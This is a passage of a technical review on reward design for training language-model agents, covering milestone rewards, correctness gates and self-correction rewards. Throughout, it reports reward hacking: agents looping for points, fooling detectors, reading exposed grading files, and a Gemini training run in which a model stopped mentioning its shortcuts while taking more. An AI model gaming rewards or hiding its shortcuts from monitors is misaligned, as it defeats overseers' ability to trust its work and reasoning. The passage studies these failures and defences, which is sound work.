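In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) let failed rollouts keep their partial credit and try to preserve the best policy in another way. For each training problem, a language model breaks a reference solution into short claims, called reasoning points, the last of which is the final answer. During training, a judge reads the model's attempt so far and counts the points it has reached. In the simplest tasks, a program can do the counting.

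If $\phi(s)$ is that count, each segment of an attempt earns the increase it produced:

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

In a multi-turn task, each turn is a segment. For long reasoning, Fu and colleagues divide the token budget into four equal segments. An attempt that stops making progress earns nothing for its later segments but keeps what it earned before.

The method also gives credit for milestones that an attempt no longer needs to reach. A graph records which milestones depend on which others, and reaching one counts as reaching all those that lead up to it. Fu and colleagues call this "shortcutting". Suppose the sales agent writes one query that leaves out the refunds and totals the rest by region, so it never exports the orders as a separate step. Once it delivers the correct sheet, it gets credit for all four milestones. Without shortcutting, it could earn less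 than an agent that followed the expected steps and failed at the end. Such departures from the expected steps were common with MiRA's subgoals.

Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same optimal policies as an outcome reward if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The rewards in a rollout add up to the number of points it has reached by the end, out of the $n$ on the list. A rollout gets all $n$ exactly when it reaches the goal. A policy can therefore average $n$ only by always reaching the goal, which is also the only way to get a perfect average from an outcome reward.

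This guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, which preserves the order of all policies. Progressive point matching preserves only the top of the ranking, and only when perfect completion is possible. It would still give policy A a higher score (three points out of four) than policy B (an average of 2.4). A policy that always finished would score higher than both, but if no policy could finish more than 60% of the time, A could remain the highest-scoring policy.

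The implementation also departs from the proof. Fu and colleagues instruct the model that builds the graph not to accept a final answer in place of specific derivations. In the example they give it, a correct final answer by itself earns credit for only nine of the ten points. This makes it harder to earn full credit by guessing, but it also means a policy that always finishes by an unusual route can score less than the maximum.

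### Does crediting each segment help?

Fu and colleagues also compare how reliable the training update is under each kind of reward, using its signal-to-noise ratio (the average size of the update divided by its random variation). If an attempt must reach $n$ points in order, and reaches each one with probability $p$ after reaching those before it, the ratio for an outcome reward is proportional to $p^{n/2}$. At $p = 0.8$, going from 8 points to 24 makes the ratio about six times smaller, so training needs roughly 35 times as many rollouts for an equally reliable update.

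Partial credit spread over a whole rollout does much better, with a ratio that typically falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Credit for each segment does better still, because luck in one part of the attempt no longer affects the credit for the other parts. With segment credit, the ratio stays roughly constant when every point depends on the previous one, and it grows as $\sqrt{n}$ when the points are independent.

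The experiments partly support this. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B solved synthetic maths problems from GSM-Infinite after each kind of training. Longer problems need more operations. The process reward came from a model that judged whether each segment was logically correct.

| Training signal | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
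| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process reward for correct reasoning | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Crediting each segment did slightly worse than an outcome reward on the shortest problems, but on the longest it was the only form of point matching that helped. The process reward did poorly at every length, which supports the idea that correct reasoning isn't the same as progress towards the answer.

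However, the gain on the longest problems also depended on an ordinary outcome reward that Fu and colleagues had added to every segment. Without it, success fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the original model's rate, even though their proof doesn't require the outcome reward. They found that this reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit.

They also left out a step of standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With that division restored, point matching reached only 7.1%, compared with 9.1% for the outcome reward. They don't report the outcome reward's result without the division, so this change could explain some of point matching's apparent benefit.

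Fu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 382 maths problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. About 95% of attempts provided a training signal with point matching, compared with about 0.2% with an outcome reward. The token limit was about 4,000 in training and about 16,000 in testing. In a single attempt, the model solved 3.5% of the problems after point matching, 0.4% after GRPO and 1.2% after the best rival method, which gave the model the start of a reference solution. With eight attempts, it solved 14.8%, 2.3% and 6.3% respectively.

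Shortcutting accounted for part of this gain. Without it, the model solved 2.1% in one attempt and 9.3% in eight. Requiring the model to reach the points in the same order as the reference solution lowered single-attempt success to 0.04%. But removing shortcutting made almost no difference when Fu and colleagues doubled the token limit during training.

These tests appear to use the same problems as the training, so they don't show how well the skill transfers. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained on somewhat easier maths problems and tested on new ones. Point matching solved 45.9% of a held-out set in one attempt, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. It also did better on the HMMT 2025 competition (37.9% compared with 35.4%), but GRPO did better on AIME 2025 (56.0% compared with 53.5%).

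Partial credit can change the best behaviour and still be useful, as the effect of the token limit shows. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original model finished none of the 382 problems. If finishing is impossible within the limit, the assumption behind the proof fails, and the best policy is the one that makes the most progress. That progress helped when the tests allowed more tokens. When training allowed 8,000 tokens, some attempts could finish, and the model learned to guess early and stop. It then solved fewer problems when given eight attempts (12.5%), though slightly more when given one (3.9%).

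It is unclear how well this carries over to agents that act on files, databases and websites. Fu and colleagues assume that progress never decreases, which suits mathematics, where a proved lemma stays proved. But a sales agent can lose progress by overwriting the right orders. Point matching would give both the overwrite and the repair a reward of 0, where the overwrite would otherwise get −0.25. Like ADMIRE, it therefore gives the agent little direct reason to redo the export.

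## How do agents game milestone rewards, and what stops them?

An agent can game milestone rewards by collecting the same reward repeatedly, triggering the milestone detector without making progress, or settling for partial credit. Rewarding each milestone only once stops the repetition, and checking the state of the environment makes the detector harder to fool. A *correctness gate*, which gives process rewards only when the final result is correct, removes the reason to settle for partial credit. However, the gate also denies credit to failed rollouts, where agents need it most.

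### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

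The targets were in effect milestones that gave a reward every time the agent hit them. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as also happened with the bicycle that rode in circles. The layout of the course mattered too. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever on a track without the lagoon. A designer who studies the reward without the environment can therefore miss the problem.

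Agents found the same kind of loop in a set of battles based on the game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded them for damaging the health or shields of enemy units, but the units of one side, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to spare units they could have destroyed, let the shields recover, and damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

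### Paying for each milestone once

If each target in the lagoon had given a reward only once, then after hitting all three, the boat would have had to move on to earn more. In the sales example, the agent would earn ¼ for its first correct export of the orders and nothing for later ones.

The simplest safeguard is to keep a list of milestones and cross each one off when the agent reaches it, so that it earns credit only once. ADMIRE, the phone-agent method, also checks only for the next milestone on its list. This fixed order stops an agent from getting credit early for an easy milestone, for example by emailing the manager a sheet before it has calculated anything. But under these rules, an agent that loses a milestone gets no credit for regaining it, and one that takes an unexpected route can miss credit it deserves. In Fu and colleagues' maths experiments, requiring the reference solution's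 order cut single-attempt success to almost nothing. Potential-based shaping subtracts the credit whenever an agent loses a milestone, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly losing and regaining it, and no list is needed.

Rewarding each milestone only once also requires the software to detect when two events reach the same milestone. If it identified exports by file name, the sales agent could save the same table under five names and be rewarded five times. The rule should therefore tie the reward to the result, such as "a correct table of last quarter's orders exists", and not to each event that produces it.

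### When a model scores every step

A *process reward model* is trained to judge whether each step in a piece of reasoning is correct. It has no fixed list of milestones, so it can give credit to any step that looks right. If training adds up the scores, longer solutions earn more. For example, a solution with five necessary steps that score 0.9 each earns 4.5. Adding ten correct but useless restatements of the question, also at 0.9 each, raises the total to 13.5.

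In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a model rewarded for each step learned to raise its total reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores then cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

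*Stop Summation* (2025) introduced another remedy, PURE, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring remaining step instead of by the sum. The padded solution above would then be worth 0.9, the same as the short one, and a single step that scored 0.2 would bring either down to 0.2. However, each extra step is another chance of a low score, so using the minimum can teach a model to leave out steps that it needs. PURE worked best when training also rewarded correct final answers on about a tenth of the problems.

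DeepSeek-AI avoided learned step rewards when it trained R1-Zero. The company reported that a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning, that neither people nor models can label steps well enough at scale, and that a policy will learn to exploit a learned reward during long training. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

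Those objections apply less to an agent whose steps leave results that a program can check. For example, a program can compare an exported table with the order database, but it can't judge whether a paragraph of algebra was a useful step. Newer work has mostly kept step-level credit but based it on something more specific than whether a step looks correct. BEACON uses rules about the environment, and Fu and colleagues use reference points, which worked better in their tests than a reward for correct reasoning.

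### Satisfying the detector without making progress

An agent can game even a milestone that is rewarded only once if it can trigger the milestone without doing the work. In one early experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also recount, people watched video of a simulated robot hand from a single angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

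A detector that reads only descriptions of actions, like ADMIRE's text matcher, is similarly limited. A *state-based check* would catch an export from the wrong year by opening the file and reading the dates. To fool it, the agent would have to change what the check examines, and the easiest way to do that is often to complete the task. But the check catches only the problems its author thought to test for.

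*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes more varied failures from training Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work. Some of the automatically generated tasks were impossible, such as interpreting images through an online service without a working access key. The agent could then invent a plausible description, which the grader sometimes rewarded as progress. In other cases, agents could find the answers in grading files that the environment exposed too early, or in public copies of the dataset the task came from.

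The choice of training tasks can make gaming worse. Developers often keep tasks that the model solves occasionally, because a task it never solves gives no training signal. If a task's intended tool is broken, the only rollouts that pass may be those that cheat, for example by reading the service's database directly. The task then looks difficult but solvable, and reinforcement learning makes the model cheat more often.

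Accio Team now test each task before training on it. A reference run has to show that an agent can complete the task with the permitted tools, and deliberately bad runs have to earn lower grades. They add the grading files only after the agent can no longer act. They audit complete rollouts, first with automatic detectors and then by reviewing what the agent did in context. They use each confirmed case of gaming to improve the detectors.

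In their latest audit of 4,352 rollouts, the researchers confirmed four cases of gaming (0.09%), all on the same task. They conclude that gaming at this scale comes mainly from faulty tasks and graders, not from a model that sets out to deceive. The concentration on one task fits that explanation, but the count is conservative because they confirmed a case only when they could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they did not count unfinished work as gaming. The audit also can't show how common gaming would have been without the other defences.

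Finished models still sometimes take such shortcuts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test in which the security company Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios with an opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate in the test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. The test measures behavior after all of a model's training, so it can't show how much milestone rewards contributed.

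### Settling for partial credit

An agent can also reach milestones without cheating and never finish the task. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which the player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers usually train on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Dharna and colleagues write that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

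Rewarding each monster only once would not have changed this, because new monsters kept arriving. The designer could instead give one reward for each kind of monster or each new level, but an agent might still do best by collecting the safe early rewards and avoiding the dangerous levels below.

On AutomationBench, a test of work across several business applications, the language-model agent Occamy-1.0 earns 69.1% of the partial credit but fully completes only 27.6% of tasks. This gap more likely reflects how hard it is to meet every requirement of a long task than an agent learning to settle for partial credit. The model Accio Team started from earned 39.4% of the partial credit and completed 7.5% of tasks, so completion more than tripled while partial credit rose by three-quarters. If the agent had been learning to settle, partial credit would have risen with little change in completion.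 However, AutomationBench was not among the training tasks, so these results can't show directly what the reward encouraged.

One defence is to reduce the milestone reward as training goes on. ADMIRE lowers its milestone weight by 1% each epoch. In the earlier comparison at ADMIRE's initial weight, a policy that reached three-quarters of the milestones but never finished scored slightly higher than one that finished 20% of the time. With the decay, the first policy loses that lead after 12 epochs, but it keeps its lead over a policy that finishes 5% of the time for about 150. The decay therefore works slowly on hard tasks, where an agent is most likely to settle for milestones. By then the policy may have stopped trying the riskier route, and then a lower milestone weight won't make it start again.

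### Making process rewards depend on a correct result

A correctness gate deals with settling more directly. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using searches of Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature to check the facts. The reward has one part for a correct judgment and one for choosing suitable search tools:

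$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,[R_{\text{correct}} > 0]\,R_{\text{tool}}.$$

The bracket is the gate, which equals 1 if the judgment is correct and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model earns 1.5 for a correct judgment with suitable searches, 1 for a correct judgment without them, and 0 for a wrong judgment, however well it searched.

Without the gate, a wrong judgment with suitable searches could earn 0.5, and the model began to search excessively, both in training and in later tests. When the tool reward was removed and only correct judgments earned a reward, the model avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. Doubling the size of the gated reward, $\lambda$, to 1 made no statistically significant difference to accuracy (89.6% compared with 86.9%). In this experiment, the model needed some reward for searching, and the gate kept it from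 searching just to earn that reward.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After training with a single reward for correctness plateaued, Verma switched to a weighted sum of five parts. The main part was the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The second rewarded "grounding", the overlap between the answer and the passages the agent retrieved. The other three penalized too many tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

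Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of test questions the agent answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while its training score rose to about 0.50. About 88% of its answers were grounded. At step 1,302, training collapsed into outputs that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the underlying cause.

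Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, but the accompanying figures show about one query per question at step 1,000, and the reward penalised extra searches. The agent more likely exploited the reward by searching once and building its answer from the words it found, which earns grounding credit whether or not the answer is right.

Verma's solution was to multiply all four secondary parts by a gate that opens gradually:

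$$R = \text{F1} + g(\text{F1}) \times (\text{grounding} - \text{penalties}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The gate is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma argues that a gradual gate is better than an abrupt one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that shouldn't matter for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. A more convincing advantage is that a half-right answer still earns some credit for good searching.

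This gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a failed rollout with ten pointless searches scores no worse than a failed rollout with one. The penalties also have to stay small, because if they added up to more than about 1.37, a perfect answer would earn less than a completely wrong one.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the gaming. The account is a plausible example of an exploited reward, but it is weak evidence of how much a gate helps, because it comes from one author's small-scale work and the measurements are noisy. In a later comparison, the agent with the additive reward did worse than the gated agent but did not collapse, so the gate seems to help training without being essential. Early tests used about 36 questions from each dataset. In two later tests with 500 questions per dataset, the same gated agent scored 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than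 the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, and Verma has not resolved it.

The two studies also got different results when only the final answer was rewarded. The OpenReward judge searched too little, while Verma's agent searched far more than it needed to, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600 as training collapsed. The difference may come from the tasks. A judge that picks one of two answers is right half the time by guessing. Guessing works much less often on open questions, where another search sometimes helps and carries no penalty. Verma attributes the extra searches to the missing penalty on tool calls, but paused the experiment that removed only that penalty at about step 250, too early to confirm this.

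### What a gate costs

A strict gate removes milestone credit when it is most useful, which is when every rollout in a group fails. In the earlier example of eight failed sales rollouts, partial credit let the policy learn from how far each one got. With a gate, all eight would earn 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. In NetHack, where agents almost never win, a gate would remove nearly all of the reward.

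OpenReward largely avoids this problem because its judging task is easy to get right by chance. Its training compares five rollouts at a time, and five independent guesses between two answers are all wrong only 3% of the time. By contrast, an agent that completes 1% of its tasks fails every rollout in 92% of groups of eight. A gate's success on the judging task is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a long task that the agent rarely completes.

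When every success must reach the same milestones, a gate stops agents from gaming them but also cancels the milestone reward's effect on training. Every rollout that delivers the correct sales sheet, for example, has reached all four milestones. If reaching all four adds ½ to the reward, each success gets 1.5 and each failure gets 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as if the agent had been rewarded only for completion. A gated reward for a whole rollout can change training only if it covers something that differs between successful rollouts, such as the number of searches, and both studies of gates used rewards of that kind.

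When success is rare, Verma suggests first training the model on demonstrations, adding partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. A gradual gate also helps if the verifier can measure degrees of correctness. Another compromise is to let failed rollouts keep their credit but cap it below the reward for success, as ADMIRE's settings do. The cap ensures that a successful rollout gets more reward than a failed one, but a policy that sometimes succeeds can still get less on average than one that always gets most of the way to success, as the comparison of policies above shows.

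The defences fail in different ways, so designers usually need more than one.

| Defence | What it stops | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-only payment | Collecting one milestone in a loop | Stopping before the end | No credit for regaining a lost milestone |
| Ordered milestones | Taking easy later milestones first | A false match for the next milestone | Blocks credit for unexpected routes |
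| Decaying weight | Settling for partial credit late in training | Habits learned early on | Less help with tasks that still fail |
| State-based check | Actions that only look like progress | Anything the check leaves out | Someone has to write it for each environment |
| Correctness gate | Earning credit without a correct result | Mistakes by the final verifier | No credit when every rollout fails |

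The evidence for these safeguards is uneven. Rewarding each milestone only once necessarily removes the gain from repeating it, as long as the software can recognise the repeat. OpenReward and Verma each tested a gate by removing it, though neither used it on milestones in a long task. ADMIRE's test of decay found no benefit. When the agent seldom completes a task, state-based milestones seem a safer starting point than a strict gate, provided each is rewarded only once and their total is well below the reward for completion. A designer could add a gate later, once most groups contain a successful attempt, to control how the agent works.

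### When the reward depends on what the agent writes

Some process signals come from the agent's own words, such as its description of an action, its estimate of its progress or its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

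Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of words associated with gaming the reward fell by 61% over the run, but features of its solutions associated with gaming became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't disclose rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were roughly 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour got worse.

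The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model can learn more of them during training regardless of what happens to its reasoning.

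A milestone reward, which credits claims of progress, probably has the same weakness as Google's penalty for admitting to cheating, because in both cases the model can change its score by changing its words. If the sales agent earned credit for writing that it had checked the dates, it could learn to write this without opening the table. Similarly, a reward for phrases of doubt could teach the agent to repeat steps for show. RePro also carries this risk because it rewards changes in the model's own estimates of its progress, although the model makes those estimates after the outcome is known and RePro also rewards completion.

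It is safer to calculate rewards from the state of the environment and use the agent's reasoning only to look for gaming. An auditor who finds a shortcut in the reasoning can fix the task that allowed it, but penalizing the reasoning can leave the shortcut in place and remove the easiest way to find it. Google follows a version of this policy, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. It uses what its monitors find to fix weaknesses in training environments, but avoids training models against the monitors or using their output as a reward. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of caution has so far kept the reasoning useful for monitoring, but warns that indirect pressure may still be making it less informative.

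## Can a model be rewarded for correcting its own answer?

Rewarding a model for correcting its own answers can work, but in the best-known experiment, most of the gain on maths came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and little came from fixing more wrong answers. The designer also has to decide which attempt to reward. If a successful correction raises the reward for the first attempt too, the model can get more reward by answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself. Most of the evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, where a wrong first attempt does no damage.

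### Why copying corrections failed

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each maths problem twice. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to fix any it found. They gave the same instruction whether or not the first answer was right, so the model had to find any errors itself, which is called intrinsic self-correction. A verifier scored the answers during training but gave the model no help during testing.

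Before training, the model's accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it changed far more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse.

The researchers first tried fine-tuning the model to copy examples of corrections. One set of examples, built with STaR, contained the model's own successful corrections. The other paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last two columns of the table show shares of all problems, and the last row shows their final method, SCoRe.

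| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
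| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every example in the first set changes a wrong answer into a right one, so the set doesn't teach the model when to leave an answer alone. Right-to-right examples do teach this, but the model then left answers alone too often. With paired answers, its revisions no longer changed whether any answer was correct. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*, in which the model gives its best first answer and then makes few or no edits.

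The other problem was *distribution shift*. The wrong answers in the training examples came from the original model, but the trained model makes different mistakes. As fine-tuning on paired answers continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed too

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. However, when the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the second's lead over the first didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases.

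In this setup, the model can earn the full reward on a training problem either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Only correcting teaches a skill that helps when the model gets a new problem wrong. Because the same parameters produce the first and second answers, training can raise the second answer's accuracy just by improving the first. Once the model rarely changes its answer, it also produces few corrections for the reward to reinforce.

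SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its probabilities for the first answer drift from the original model's. The model therefore can't earn its reward by giving a better first answer and has to improve the second. This stage is meant to break the habit of repeating the first answer before the main training starts. Kumar and colleagues don't expect it to produce the best model.

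### Who gets paid for the correction?

The second stage rewards both attempts. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns $r_1$, and the second earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $\alpha = 10$. The second term is a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and a penalty for the reverse.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt | Total |
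|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The totals would create a bad incentive if the algorithm credited them to the first attempt. A model that could already solve the problem would earn 11 by writing a wrong answer and then fixing it, compared with 2 for being right both times. If the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, a wrong first answer would earn more on average than a right one if the model fixed more than 2/11 of its errors, or about 18%, compared with the 14.5% it fixed after SCoRe training.

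SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. A right first answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever happens next. (The bonus isn't potential-based shaping, because it takes back credit for a right first answer that the model never received.)

With credit assigned this way, the bonus has the same effect on training, on average, as multiplying the reward for a right second answer by 11. A right second answer earns 11 instead of 0 after a wrong first answer, and 1 instead of −10 after a right first answer, so the difference is 11 in both cases. Subtracting $r_1$ changes how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction. In effect, SCoRe gives extra weight to the second answer without specifically rewarding a change from the first.

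Kumar and colleagues also tested a version in which the first attempt earned its own reward plus 80% of the second attempt's. The model again collapsed to leaving its answers unchanged. But this test used $\alpha = 1$, which gives the first attempt a reward of 1.6 if the model is wrong and then corrects itself, and 1.8 if it is right both times. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong would therefore have lowered the reward. At $\alpha = 10$ the two rewards are 8.8 and 1.8, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model has a strong incentive to get the first answer wrong.

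### Fewer spoiled answers or more repairs?

SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss on the second attempt into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 points (six problems out of 500) came from correcting more wrong answers. The second figure slightly understates the gain in correction because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct. It corrected 14.5% of them, up from 9.5% before training.

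Repairs mattered more in programming. The researchers trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on short Python exercises and tested it on another set, HumanEval. Training increased the accuracy gain from the second attempt from 3.0 to 12.2 percentage points. The second attempt fixed a wrong program on 15.2% of problems, up from 7.9%, and broke a correct one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%. First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, or about two problems, which is too small a drop to suggest that the model had learned to write worse first programs.

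The programming tests also show why training a model on its own mistakes matters. A model fine-tuned on paired answers repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe (60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

Removing parts of SCoRe gave these results on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
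| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Second stage replaced by fine-tuning | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Training with an ordinary reward for single answers produced the best first attempts, but the model still made them worse when it revised them. The bonus added 1.8 points, or nine problems, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on it. The full method's second answers were only 2.6 points better than the first answers of the model trained on single attempts, and they took two attempts instead of one.

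Revision used extra computing better than plain sampling. Kumar and colleagues allowed 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points with 32 independent solutions and by 10.5 points with 16 solutions that were each revised once. But further rounds of revision added little, and the researchers had trained the model for only one.

### A reward for holding and yielding

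SCoRe's instruction gives the model no reason to think that any particular step is wrong. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) studies what happens when the model is given an argument against its answer. In the paper's method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question and then, in a separate context, writes a case against its own answer. It then returns to the answering role, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer. Training updates only the answering role, so the model is not rewarded for how well it argues against itself.

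Leaving out small format penalties, the reward is

$$R = \beta\,c_{\text{final}} + 0.4\,c_{\text{verdict}} + c_{\text{first}} - 0.5\,[\text{abandoned}] - 0.5\,[\text{refused}].$$

Each $c$ is 1 if that part is correct and 0 otherwise. The first penalty applies when the model abandons a correct answer. The second applies when the first answer is wrong, the challenge is correct, and the final answer is still wrong. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 if the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, and 1 otherwise.

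The two penalties match because penalising only abandoned answers would encourage the model never to change its mind, while penalising only refusals would encourage it to give in. Raising the penalty for refusing from 0.5 to 2 made the model hold right answers 5.3 points less often and accept right challenges 6.5 points more often. The average of the two rates barely changed, so the penalties affect how readily the model gives in but don't by themselves make it better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

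Abbasloo and Cheng report that they observed the spoiled-first-answer exploit in their own code, but they give no figures for how often it arises. Their method needs protection from it because it credits the whole exchange as one rollout, so the total reward also reaches the first answer. With the reward above, the model earns 2.4 for keeping a right first answer, as long as the verdict is also right. It earns 1.4 for correcting a wrong answer by accepting a valid challenge, and 2.4 for finding the right answer when both sides were wrong. Spoiling the first answer can therefore at best break even, whereas under SCoRe's totals it would raise the reward from 2 to 11.

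Training with Self-Disagreement did not noticeably lower the accuracy of first answers. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B got 55.6% of its first answers right, compared with 54.1% after training on accuracy alone. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%. The models could still be spoiling some first answers on problems they find easy to fix, but these averages rule out the exploit on any large scale.

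Abbasloo and Cheng trained a version of SCoRe on the same data, again with $\alpha = 10$. They tested all the models on 327 questions against 17 challengers, most of them other models.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Corrected a wrong answer after a right challenge | All final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
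| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

Models trained with SCoRe changed their answers in response to wrong challenges about as readily as the original models did. SCoRe training had not included opposing arguments, so this tests whether the skill transfers. SCoRe did help when the models faced only their own objections. On the nine benchmarks, final accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 50.0% to 53.2% with SCoRe and to 55.9% with Self-Disagreement.

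Self-Disagreement's large gain on the 327 questions comes partly from the mix of cases. For Qwen3-8B, a right answer was paired with a wrong challenge about three times as often as the reverse, so a model that kept its first answer more often would score higher even if its judgement were no better. When every model received the same first answers and challenges, Self-Disagreement's average of the two rates was 5.1 points above the original for Qwen3-8B and 17.2 points above it for Gemma-2 9B. Its judgement therefore improved, but on Qwen3-8B by much less than the rise from 53.3% to 88.9%. It also failed to correct almost half of its wrong answers when the challenge was right.

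On Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe's first answers averaged 32.9% accuracy across the nine benchmarks, about four points below the other trained models' first answers, and their accuracy varied widely between training runs. Mild spoiling could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that SCoRe spends half of its training keeping first answers close to the original model's, which were right only 27.0% of the time.

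### Rewarding only the reflection

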